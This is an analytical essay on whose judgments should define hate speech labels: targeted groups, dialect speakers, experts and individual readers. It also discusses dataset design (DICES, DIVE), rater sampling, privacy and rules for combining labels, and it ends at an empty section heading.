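Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) argue in *ModelCitizens* that labels from the targeted group should be the gold standard. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 items, most of them machine-written posts with an invented conversation around them. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated how toxic each item would be to that group.

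Members and outsiders labeled 27.5% of items differently, though with three raters in each group, some of that disagreement would occur by chance. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews. For posts about Asians, the reverse was more common.

The question gave the members an advantage because they could draw on their own reactions, while outsiders had to predict someone else's. That makes members the natural judges of whether a post would hurt their group, but not necessarily the best judges of whether it breaks Meta's policy or Canadian law.

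People defend the targeted group's claim to decide with three arguments that are often conflated: its members know more about what the words mean, they bear the harm, and other people outvote them elsewhere. The distinction matters because the arguments justify different powers for the group.

The argument from knowledge draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy that Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply to AI in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. According to this theory, people's social position affects what they can know. Marginalised groups can develop concepts and habits of attention that help them notice things others miss. For example, a Black woman may recognise "strong Black woman" as a harmful stereotype where other people hear a compliment.

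In standpoint theory, people achieve a standpoint by reflecting on oppression and resisting it together. Belonging to an oppressed group isn't enough, and outsiders who take part can achieve a standpoint too. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (2021) adds that whether a standpoint brings better knowledge depends on the context and can be tested empirically. Cercas Curry and colleagues put more weight on experience itself. They argue that no guideline can substitute for a lifetime of it, and that raters who lack the relevant experience should be able to say so instead of guessing.

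Disagreement among members of the group weakens the case for treating membership as a credential more than it weakens the argument for consulting them. Chance and colleagues describe two members who gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Members agreed most on whether a slur was derogatory, but even on that question Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.33 for each of the three slurs. If members know different things, an evaluator learns more by asking them why they chose a label than by counting the labels.

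Judging posts that attack several groups takes several kinds of knowledge. One rater in the same study was uncomfortable labelling posts that also contained slurs or names for groups the rater didn't belong to. Of the 300 posts, 25 contained more than one of the three slurs. The obvious remedy is to ask members of each group about the part that concerns them.

Disputes over which groups qualify matter least when a group's claim rests on its members' ability to catch coded attacks that outsiders miss. An evaluator can test that ability in any group, including police officers or Republicans, without first deciding how oppressed the group is.

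### Who bears the harm

Hateful content that a system misses exposes the targeted group to abuse, and false positives can silence the group's members when they use reclaimed slurs or describe attacks on themselves. Denton and colleagues therefore tell dataset builders to ask which communities would suffer most if the rater pool left them out.

The usual reply is that nobody should judge their own case, and the vaccine experiment suggests that people do protect their own side. But outsiders have a stake too. Cercas Curry and colleagues note that people avoid calling a statement racist if they agree with it, because the label would then apply to them.

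People who bear the harm seem to have a stronger claim to decide the trade-off between errors than to decide the facts. A patient decides whether an operation is worth the risk, but not what the scan shows. Similarly, the people a detector affects have a claim to help set its threshold, and so to help decide how many harmless posts it may flag to catch one more hateful post.

This argument holds even when members of the group disagree. If three members in ten find a post degrading, it hurts those three whatever the other seven think, so a majority vote would hide the harm. The other seven also have a stake if they use the same words among themselves and want to keep using them.

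When a post attacks several groups, members of one group can't excuse it on behalf of another. *ModelCitizens* includes a post telling women not to wear the hijab and lists Muslims as the target, so a Muslim man counts as a member of the targeted group and a non-Muslim woman counts as an outsider. Muslim women arguably have a stronger claim to judge the post than either.

An evaluator could label a post hateful whenever a panel from any targeted group does, but this increases false positives. If two panels each wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent, about 10% of harmless posts will be mislabeled.

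Disputes over which groups qualify weaken this argument most. Suvarna and colleagues narrowed 13 groups to eight, partly because those eight were more likely to face hate in North America and partly because they had enough members on the recruitment site. A group can therefore lose its say because it is hard to recruit, regardless of how much harm it suffers.

People also disagree on moral grounds about how much say powerful groups should have. *Hateful Counterspeech* (Lepoutre, 2022) examines whether hateful replies by oppressed groups differ fundamentally from the hateful speech of dominant ones. An evaluator who thinks they do will give dominant groups less say over posts that attack those groups. Research on raters can't settle this, so evaluators have to take an answer from the policy or the law, or defend their own openly.

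### Who gets outvoted

Suppose a group makes up 13% of a rater pool, as Black people did in the first survey by Sap and colleagues. If three raters drawn at random label each post, 66% of posts will have no rater from the group, and fewer than 5% will have a majority from it. Adding more random raters brings in more members of the group but makes them even less likely to form a majority.

This argument supports giving the group extra seats or a separate count, but not making it the only judge. Forum moderators seem to agree. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) reports that 18 moderators, allowed to choose a jury of raters, picked nearly three times as many non-white jurors as the full rater pool would have supplied.

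The argument about being outvoted doesn't always apply to groups with a strong claim on other grounds. Women are the majority of crowd workers in the United States, according to Denton and colleagues, so men are unlikely to outvote them there on posts about women. Women may still know more about misogyny than men do and suffer more from it.

A majority can also outvote a minority inside a group. If a panel of LGBTQ raters is mostly gay men, they could outvote the trans raters about an anti-trans slur. If a post attacks both a large group and a small one, pooling their votes lets the large group decide for both. Whether a group needs protection from being outvoted also depends on the rater pool, because a majority in one country may be a minority in another.

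Giving targeted groups more say also gives them more work, much of it reading abuse about themselves. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this work may be an unfair burden if the groups don't get a better service in return.

### Speakers of the author's dialect

People who speak the dialect a post is written in may not belong to the group it attacks. When a Black man uses African American English to insult women, for example, other speakers of the dialect are well placed to say what the words mean, but many of them are men and so aren't targets of the insult.

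*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) offers some evidence that community membership helps raters read the dialect, although its raters labelled emotions in tweets, not hate. Members of the dialect's community agreed with each other slightly more than outsiders did, with differences in Cohen's kappa of at most 0.07. The researchers used only members' labels as their reference. Members saw more of most emotions, but outsiders saw more disgust in tweets with many dialect features.

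Some dataset builders already hire on this basis. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), researchers hired six native speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo. The researchers looked for frequent social media users who would understand the slang, and four of the six belonged to groups targeted by hate speech.

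Fluent speakers can still share their community's prejudices. They may understand an anti-gay joke and see nothing wrong with it. A post can also reach people its author didn't have in mind. Díaz and colleagues note that drag queens' playful insults can look like harassment to strangers, and even a newcomer to drag may mistake them for malice. The researchers leave it to platforms to decide when a stranger's offence should count.

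Their own test is what the insults accomplish. They liken the drag queens' insults to the exercises of the Cynic philosopher Diogenes, who rolled in hot sand and hugged snow-covered statues to harden himself. Understanding and consent can't be enough to make an insult acceptable, since the two homophobes also understand and accept each other's slurs. Díaz and colleagues would allow offensive language whenever it verifiably does no harm, but raters could rarely verify that from a single post.

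It makes sense to divide the work. People who speak the dialect a post is written in can say what its author is doing, for example joking, quoting or threatening, and another judge can then decide whether the rule allows it. If no speaker explains the post, the second judge may misread it and apply the right rule to something the author didn't mean.

### Trained experts and moderators

Experts can learn a definition properly, apply it consistently and explain their decisions. The best-known comparison with amateurs is a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, whose experts were feminist and anti-racist activists. According to Chance and colleagues, the study found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even when both had training. Denton and colleagues report that including the activists' perspectives produced better-aligned models.

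The result goes against the stereotype that activists see hate everywhere. It also fits the idea that people achieve a standpoint through engagement, because Waseem chose these experts for their activism and not simply for belonging to a group. It doesn't show that the activists were right, since a stricter definition also produces fewer hate labels, and a model's measured performance depends on whose labels are used to test it.

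Experts can also misjudge content. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar biases in experts and crowd workers. Stanford HAI reports that up to a third of expert raters disagree with each other about an average comment. Formal training also may not provide the knowledge raters need. Denton and colleagues cite work by Desmond Patton and others on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, which raters needed to know the local language and gang activity to judge well.

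Trained moderators still have the best claim to decide how a written policy applies. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) argues that the choice of raters depends mostly on whether the labelling is prescriptive or descriptive, and that people unconnected to the targeted group can do prescriptive work. Denton and colleagues likewise accept that a dataset meant to capture a platform's policies may require raters to set their own experience aside. But moderators can only apply a rule to what they notice, so they need someone to consult about unfamiliar words.

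### Each reader for themselves

Kumar and colleagues got much better results from adjusting Perspective to each person than to each demographic group, so letting each reader decide has some appeal.

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that chooses which posts to hide from each reader. It keeps a profile of the reader's tolerance on ten dimensions, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A manager model reads each post and passes it to one or more of three other models, which play a sociologist, a linguist and a psychologist. If their assessments differ, another model can imitate the reader. A final model decides whether to hide the post, and the system updates the profile as the reader flags posts or leaves them alone.

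The researchers tested the system on 100 profiles built from the labels of people in an existing dataset. The table shows its macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Filter | Macro F1 against each person's own labels |
|---|---|
| One rule for everybody | 61.8% |
| One model with the person's profile | 74.5% |
| The full system | 81.5% |

Personal information clearly helped. But BERTweet, an older model that uses no information about the reader, had scored 80.5% on the same dataset in another team's test. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but that score suggests that the single rule was a weak baseline.

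The full system caught 750 of the 752 posts that people considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they considered harmless, or about a third. Gajewska and colleagues defend this by arguing that seeing unwanted hate is usually worse for a reader than missing a harmless post. That may be true for some readers, but a system built around individual preferences should let readers choose for themselves.

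The deeper objection to personal filters is that hiding a post from one reader doesn't protect the person it attacks. If someone posts a woman's address and urges people to visit her, a filter may hide the post from her, but others can still read it. *Who Do You Speak For?* (Barnes, 2023) treats online abuse as a collective act that subordinates its targets, and a target can't undo that by not seeing the posts. Díaz and colleagues argue that an antisemitic message can do harm even if its only recipient isn't offended, because it may incite hatred or violence. A personal filter would let that message through because the recipient doesn't mind it.

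Gajewska and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want the platform to keep enforcing a minimum standard and personal filters to handle only cases that depend heavily on context. They also worry about making victims do the moderating, so they suggest letting readers subscribe to profiles written by civil society groups. With those limits, readers have the best claim to decide what they see, but no special say in what stays online.

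### Prejudice as a view or as an error

Any of these pools may include people who share the prejudice in a post. Raters with more racist beliefs tend to rate anti-Black posts as less racist, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count their labels as a legitimate view or treat them as bias in the measurement.

The case for political balance rests on fairness. Hate speech rules affect arguments about immigration, religion and gender, and a panel from one side could treat its opponents' ordinary opinions as violations. For *HateBR* (2021), a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, researchers deliberately chose both liberal and conservative raters, though all were women who had a doctorate or were working on one. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers hired six people in Germany to label anti-immigrant TikTok comments but did not screen them for politics. The paper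 lists this as a limitation and recommends that future studies recruit across the political spectrum.

An evaluator who chooses a politically balanced panel has to accept some labels from people who share a post's prejudice. The evaluator must also decide what counts as balanced, since equal numbers from two parties may not match either the electorate or the platform's users. The gold labels will change as people's politics change. If a post divides the parties completely, a panel with equal numbers from each will tie.

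The case for screening raters starts from Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument that shared stereotypes within a culture determine what is hateful, so a rater who misses such a stereotype has made a mistake. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) takes the same approach. It reports that sexist attitudes and political leaning significantly affected the accuracy of 109 raters at labelling misogynistic posts. But calling this "accuracy" assumes that the researchers already have the right answers.

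Screening therefore requires an evaluator to adopt a theory of prejudice and a fair way to test for it. Some people would say that the questionnaire on racist beliefs that Sap and colleagues used partly measures political opinions. Its scores have a correlation of 0.70 with conservatism. If both follow bell curves, excluding the fifth of raters with the highest scores would remove people who are, on average, about one standard deviation more conservative than the whole pool, so a screen for racism would also filter raters by their politics, even if nobody intended it to.

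Raters' stated reasons aren't enough to determine whose judgments should count either. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites a finding by Roussos and Dovidio that people with more anti-Black prejudice tended to invoke free speech when hate speech targeted Black people. But some raters who appeal to free speech are sincere. To tell the difference, an evaluator could show raters the same insult aimed at a different group and check whether they are equally tolerant. The test is imperfect because someone who believes that attacks on powerful groups are less serious will also give different answers.

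Excluding raters for disagreeing with the majority is worse. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish prejudice from statistical bias, which here means distance from the average answer. If most raters miss a racist reference and one Black rater catches it, that rater is the statistical outlier, but the average answer may reflect prejudice.

Screening raters on clear cases is easier to defend. In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) ask dataset builders which perspectives would be harmful to include, and give an example that excludes raters who miss unambiguously toxic tweets. A fair test would also include plainly harmless posts, because otherwise it would favour people who flag everything. A conservative or a liberal would pass if they recognised dehumanising language and left ordinary criticism alone. Somebody still has to choose the clear cases, but outsiders can inspect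 those more easily than a rater's beliefs.

Whether to screen raters depends on what the labels are for. A survey of public reactions should include prejudiced people, but when raters apply a definition or a policy, a prejudice that makes them misapply it causes errors. For that task, an evaluator can recruit across the political spectrum and exclude anyone who mislabels clear cases.

### Matching judges to uses

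The table lists a role for each claimant in four uses of a detector. A safety benchmark here means a public test that many developers use to compare models. Because it isn't based on any single platform's policy, its makers have the most freedom in choosing judges and the greatest need to justify their choice.

| Claimant | Legal compliance | Platform enforcement | Safety benchmark | A user's own filter |
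|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Shapes the law through elections | Comments on the policy | Provides a separate set of labels for comparison | No role |
| Platform's users | No special role | Comment on the policy and report posts | Provide labels if the benchmark is about their site | Supply default settings for new users |
| Targeted group | Explains coded attacks and their effects | Helps write the policy and set the threshold | Provides the main labels for posts about the group, with disagreements shown | Offers profiles that readers can adopt |
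| Dialect speakers | Explain what the words mean | Explain what the words mean | Label posts in their dialect | Help the filter interpret their dialect |
| Experts and moderators | Lawyers who know the case law decide | Trained moderators decide under the policy | Check that labels fit the published definition | Enforce the platform's minimum standard |
| Individual reader | No special role | Can report posts and appeal decisions | No special role | Decides everything above the minimum standard |

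## Building a dataset that keeps each rater's judgment

Benchmark makers might collect labels from a targeted group, speakers of the author's dialect and the general public. If they store only one majority vote per post, nobody can find out later what any of those groups thought. Keeping every rater's label avoids this, but the makers have to plan for it before they recruit raters, because they can't learn much about a group from individual labels unless enough of its members have rated the same posts.

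### Weak and strong perspectivism

Researchers who want to keep individual labels often call their position perspectivism. They hold that some disagreement among raters is information to keep and use, not error to remove. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists collect labels from as many people as they can, but may still combine them into one. A meeting where raters agree on a label also counts as weak perspectivism, as long as everyone can speak before the group decides. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

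Their argument extends beyond matters of opinion. In one radiology study they cite, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and no expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. Every expert would therefore dispute at least 11% of the gold labels. The majority could still be right, because a scan has a correct diagnosis and the majority may well find it more often than any single expert does. But when raters are asked whether a post offends them, there is no single correct answer for a vote to find.

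Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge three drawbacks of keeping each rater's judgment. Researchers need more raters, most training methods expect one label per item, and models are harder to test when there is no single right answer.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on the subject. It traces disagreement to the text, the task and the rater, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. It also points out that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what a fair outcome would be. Perspectivism gives evaluators a reason to keep each rater's labels, but they need some other basis for deciding whose labels a detector should follow.

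### Are sincere labels true?

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) accuses perspectivists of confusing sincerity with truth. In Valette's view, a label shows what a rater sincerely thought, which is a fact about the rater and not about the post. Valette also asks why researchers who want to study raters would record their ethnicity but not whether they were tired, worried or hungry.

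Some perspectivist writing is open to Valette's objection. Valette quotes a 2015 essay by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty that offered "a new theory of truth" based on the range of answers a crowd gives. But a dataset builder can store a label without endorsing it. A sincere answer is correct in descriptive labelling but can be wrong in prescriptive labelling, where Valette's objection applies to anyone who treats a wrong answer as valid.

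A more practical worry is that raters' errors will be mistaken for perspectives, since labels alone don't separate the two. Perspectivists acknowledge the problem. Cabitza and colleagues list as an open question how to separate subjectivity from error, and when that is possible at all. Xu and Jurgens accept that recorded disagreement may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences of view.

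Individual labels make errors easier to look for, such as a rater giving every post the same answer, which can't be detected from a list of gold labels. Random carelessness tends to shrink group differences rather than create them. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another consider a post hateful, but a fifth of all answers are coin flips. The recorded shares would be 74% and 26%, so the gap would narrow from 60 points to 48. A misunderstanding common to one group is harder to catch. If raters in one country don't know an English idiom, their mistakes will look just like a cultural difference.

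Valette also objects that perspectivism does nothing to improve raters' working conditions. The work is still repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from those conditions. This objection seems right, and perspectivist theory has no answer to it. Valette proposes asking for fewer and broader judgments, for example by having people read everything a habitual hater has tweeted instead of a sample of explicitly hateful tweets. That wouldn't be enough to test a detector that judges posts one at a time, because the hater's harmless posts need labels too. But shorter sessions, better pay and more context are compatible with keeping each rater's labels, and should reduce errors.

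### DICES and DIVE

Two datasets from teams led by Google researchers show how to do this. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the safety of a chatbot's replies. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE by asking people how harmful they found AI-generated images. Both are useful as designs, but neither contains social media posts, and their results may not carry over to hate speech. The table describes DIVE and the smaller, more balanced of the two parts of DICES.

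| | DICES | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image |
| Planned groups | 12 (3 age groups × 4 ethnic groups) | 30 (2 genders × 3 age groups × 5 ethnic groups) |
| Raters kept | 104 | 637 |
| Items per rater | 350 | About 50 |
| Raters per item | 104 | About 32 |
| Total ratings | 36,400 | 31,980 |

The two datasets contain similar numbers of ratings but distribute them differently. In DICES, every rater judged every conversation, so each conversation has ratings from 23 Black raters and 22 Latino raters. In DIVE, each image has about 32 ratings spread over 30 groups, or about one per group. DIVE can therefore show how young Black women rated the images overall, but not what they as a group thought of any particular image. Combining the age and gender groups gives about six raters of each ethnicity per image.

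DICES also has labels from experts who write safety guidelines. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. Each conversation had about 100 raters, so the disagreement can't be due to a small panel, and hiring more members of the public wouldn't have removed it. The experts were probably applying a stricter standard.

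In DIVE, chance-corrected agreement between raters was only 0.24. The researchers had favoured images that divided an earlier panel of trained raters, so ordinary images would probably produce more agreement. Differences between groups were modest. A Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher harm score than a white rater, and a woman had a 55% probability of giving a higher score than a man. The groups differed less when asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, with probabilities of 53% and 52%.

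### Choosing groups and filling quotas

Dataset builders should start by listing the groups they want to draw conclusions about. For hate speech, the relevant groups depend on whom the posts attack. The rater groups in DICES and DIVE would be little help with anti-Muslim posts, since neither recruits raters by religion. In the review by Saakyan and colleagues, none of the eight datasets that recorded both country and demographics had balanced its raters on both.

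Dataset builders can't balance raters on every trait, because each added trait multiplies the number of groups. DIVE's 30 groups would become 60 if the researchers also wanted equal numbers of religious and non-religious raters. Both teams simplified for this reason. Rastogi and colleagues used two genders because they couldn't recruit enough non-binary people for every combination of age and ethnicity.

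Combining traits can still be worthwhile. Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12 overall, but the youngest Black raters scored 1.39. Most other combinations scored close to 1, and among two-trait combinations, only the scores for the two younger groups of Black raters remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. A builder with a small budget could reasonably balance ethnicity and age first and skip finer combinations.

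A quota reserves a fixed number of places for each group. If a group makes up 13% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include about 13 of its members, while a quota can guarantee 25. But the pool as a whole then no longer resembles the public. Suppose 80% of that group and 40% of everyone else would flag a post. About 45% of the public would flag it, compared with 60% of a pool split evenly between the group and everyone else. To estimate the public's view from a quota sample, researchers have to weight each group by its share of the population.

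Removing raters after recruitment can also leave groups short of their quotas. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 10 people in each of 12 groups and recruited 123, then removed 19 for low-quality work. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age group and 27 in the oldest. The quality filter removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino raters. These numbers are too small to prove the filter was unfair, but they are a good reason to recruit a few extra people in every group and report removals by group.

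### Having every group rate every post

If each group rates different posts, their labels may differ only because the posts differ. CulturalFrames, one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, has this problem because raters from each culture judged their own set of images. Builders can avoid it by having every group rate every post, even if no individual rates them all.

It also helps if raters label many of the same items. When two people have labelled the same 350 items, researchers can tell whether one is stricter overall or whether they object to different things. But the median time per DICES conversation was two minutes, so a typical rater would have spent nearly 12 hours reading conversations in which someone was trying to provoke a chatbot. DIVE raters took 37 minutes on average and were paid $22.50. They saw only the written prompt at first and could choose whether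 to view the image.

The DIVE approach seems better for hateful posts, with one addition. A builder could give every rater the same 10 or 15 posts and distribute the rest at random within each group. The shared posts would allow comparisons between individual raters without asking anyone to read abuse for 12 hours.

### Recording attitudes and checking for errors

Builders should record raters' attitudes as well as their demographics. A few questions on free speech, the harm done by hate speech and the groups the posts mention would cover much of what earlier surveys found useful. Asking these questions several days before or after the labelling would make raters less likely to match their answers to their labels.

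Cabitza and colleagues recommend asking raters how confident they are in each label and letting them choose several labels or none. An "unsure" option captures some of the same information. In DICES, about 6% of overall ratings were "unsure", and forcing those raters to choose would have added guesses to the data. DIVE includes 5,372 written comments, which can reveal that a rater misread an item.

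To measure how often raters slip, a builder can show them some posts twice, far enough apart that they won't remember their first answer. According to Xu and Jurgens, Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If random error made yes-or-no labels that inconsistent, two raters with identical views would also disagree 25% of the time. A builder who had repeated posts could then see that 30% disagreement between raters was only a little more than one rater produces alone.

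Repeated posts are less useful for deciding which raters to exclude. Suppose a builder repeats 10 posts and drops anyone who changes five or more answers. That rule would remove only 62% of people who answer at random, along with 8% of ordinary raters who change their answers a quarter of the time. Attention checks that mix plainly hateful and plainly harmless posts are better for finding careless raters.

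Filtering raters by their behaviour risks removing sincere people. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast and for raters who gave every conversation the same label. Speed is decent evidence of carelessness, but a committed defender of free speech might honestly consider all 350 conversations safe. The researchers accept that telling sincere disagreement from error needs more work. They released the removed raters' labels with a flag, as did Rastogi and colleagues. Flagging is much better than deletion because anyone who distrusts the filter can repeat the analysis without it.

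### More posts or more raters?

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per post means fewer posts. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to find the best balance between raters and posts. They modelled their simulated ratings on real datasets, including DICES, D3CODE and the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues. They also simulated two AI models, one that answered as the human raters would and a worse one whose answers were partly random, and checked how many labels it took to tell reliably which was better.

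The answer depended on how they scored the models. The first score counts how often a model matches the majority vote. The second compares the full spread of a model's answers with the spread of the raters' answers. For each score, the table gives the smallest budget they tried that worked and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Simulated ratings based on | Matching the majority vote | Matching the spread of answers |
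|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues' survey | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| D3CODE | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters are often too few, and that researchers who care about the range of opinion often need more than 10. They add that around 1,000 labels can be enough.

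Hate speech researchers should be careful with that last figure. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only eight posts, which can't represent all the groups that people attack, the dialects they write in and the coded phrases they use. The simulation lacks this variety because it draws every item from the same simple distribution. Pandita and colleagues also tried only one kind of random error and haven't checked the results against newly collected labels. The best number of raters also depended on the statistical test. When they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest difference, the best number for matching the spread of answers fell to between five and seven in these three datasets.

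Other work differs on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible than fewer responses on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that one rating on each document produces more stable rankings of AI systems than two ratings on half as many documents. These findings needn't conflict, because a second rater reveals very little about the range of opinion. A researcher who can't afford a panel large enough to show that range may as well spend the money on rating more items.

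None of these studies asks how many raters it takes to learn what one *group* thinks of one post. Suppose 60% of the raters from a group flag it. The 95% confidence interval for the whole group's share, calculated by Wilson's method, depends heavily on how many people that is:

| Raters from the group | Raters who flag the post | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 23% to 88% |
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% |
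| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |

An evaluator learns almost nothing about the group's view of that post from five raters. With 25, the evaluator can rule out near-unanimity in either direction but can't tell which side has the majority. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions so that a majority can be statistically significant. If every rater guessed at random, five raters would all agree about 6% of the time, whereas 12 would split 10 to 2 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time.

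Averages over many posts are more precise, but only if many different people supply the labels. If the same five people label 1,000 posts, the average still reflects how strict those five happen to be. If the share of posts each person flags has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across the group, the group's average flag rate has a margin of error of about 19 points with five raters and 6 points with 25, however many posts they label.

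DIVE's pay works out to about 45 cents per rating, not counting the recruitment site's fees. At that rate, $11,250 buys 25,000 ratings. That could cover five raters from each of five groups on 1,000 posts, or 25 raters from each group on 200 posts. The larger set of posts is better for measuring a detector's error rates, especially if different people rate different posts, while the smaller set is better for finding where groups really disagree.

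A builder who needs both could collect five labels per group on all 1,000 posts and then 20 more on a random 100 of them, for another $4,500. The 100 posts should be random because, if the builder chose posts on which the groups seemed to disagree, many of those differences would be due to chance.

### Releasing individual labels

Builders also have to decide how much to publish. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail:

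- only the gold label for each text
- the share of raters who chose each answer
- every rater's labels, under an anonymous ID
- the same, plus the rater's demographics or survey answers

The shares show which posts were disputed but not who disputed them. If one of three raters dissented on each of 500 posts, the dissenter could have been the same person every time or hundreds of different people, and only the individual labels show which.

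To show what gets lost, the researchers measured how closely individual raters agreed with the majority vote in existing datasets. In a dataset where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, white raters' average kappa with the majority was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. The difference was statistically significant but small, and men and women did not differ significantly. Differences between individuals were much larger. Of the 82 raters who labelled texts for disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Some of them may have been careless, but someone who receives only the gold labels can't check.

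Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding demographics when this can be done responsibly. They also want builders to document how they recruited and selected raters and assigned them texts. Cabitza and colleagues would also have builders report raters' payment, the time taken, the agreement between raters, and which labels they discarded and why. Some of this can go into a standard file that software can read. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for raters' demographics and uses DICES as an example.

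### Small groups and privacy

Removing names doesn't make raters anonymous if few of them share the same traits. The sentiment dataset had two Middle Eastern raters, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander raters and one non-binary rater. Prabhakaran and colleagues left them out of the analysis because there were too few to study, but anyone who knew that a non-binary friend had taken part could still look up every label that friend gave.

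Each rater's hate speech labels can be sensitive because they may show what that person thinks of immigrants, Muslims or gay people, and an employer or a relative might care. Scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs would be even more sensitive.

Dividing a large sample by even a few traits quickly produces small groups. DICES has 104 raters, and its published categories for gender, ethnicity and age allow 30 combinations, or about 3.5 people each, so at least one combination must have three people or fewer. DIVE has about 21 people per combination because the researchers set quotas for those traits. If DIVE also included education in four levels and sexual orientation in three, the average would fall below two.

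Consent forms offer limited protection. DICES raters could choose "prefer not to answer" for any demographic question and could leave the study at any time. But their consent form lets Google share de-identified data without limitation, and Google doesn't have to delete that data on request. Once a dataset is public, nobody can recall the copies. Before raters start, builders should tell them exactly which traits will appear next to their labels and let them refuse publication of each one separately.

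A builder can also set a minimum group size, such as 10, and merge or hide any combination of traits shared by fewer raters. Publishing age in broad bands and leaving out the exact time of each answer would help too. But merging raters into a category like "other" hides the small groups whose views often go missing from a majority vote, so it's better to recruit more people from those groups. Where that isn't possible, the builder can publish individual labels without the sensitive traits and give the full data only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

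## Combining conflicting labels into one verdict

Even if a dataset keeps every rater's label, a platform still has to leave each post up or take it down. It needs a rule for turning conflicting labels into one verdict, and every such rule gives some raters more influence than others.

### What majority vote does to a small group

Suppose a post insults a group that makes up 13% of the rater pool, and 80% of the group's members and 30% of everyone else would call the post hateful. A researcher draws five raters at random and takes a majority vote.

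Suppose 13% of raters belong to the group a post targets, and 80% of them would call the post hateful, compared with 30% of other raters. A panel of five randomly drawn raters has about a 50% chance (0.87⁵) of including nobody from the targeted group. Each rater has a 36.5% chance (0.13 × 0.80 + 0.87 × 0.30) of calling the post hateful, so a majority of the five will do so only 26% of the time. If all five came from the targeted group, that would rise to 94%. With 101 random raters, it would fall below 1%.

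The simplest alternatives only change how many raters it takes to flag a post. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, compared several such rules on Turkish tweets, including taking the lowest, highest or average of the raters' labels. For yes-or-no labels, taking the highest means flagging a post if any rater does. The table applies these rules to the post above and to a second post that only 5% of people in any group would flag.

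| Rule | First post labelled hateful | Second post labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five random raters | 26% | 0.1% |
| Any of five random raters | 90% | 23% |
| All five random raters | 0.6% | almost never |
| Majority of five raters from the targeted group | 94% | 0.1% |

Flagging a post if any rater objects protects the targeted group nearly as well as asking its members, but it lets the most sensitive or most careless rater decide and produces many more false positives. Requiring all raters to agree before flagging a post lets the most tolerant rater decide.

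Some researchers avoid the choice by keeping only posts on which everyone agreed. Dehghan and colleagues found that this systematically removes the harder cases, and that disputed posts can improve a detector if researchers handle them carefully. This filter also isn't neutral between verdicts. Five random raters would all agree about the first post 11% of the time, and in 94% of those cases they would call it harmless.

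Even the rule for ties matters. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the AfriHate datasets label a post "hate" when two of its four raters choose "hate" and the other two choose another label. Under that rule, four randomly chosen raters would label the first post hateful 46% of the time.

### What detectors learn from disputed posts

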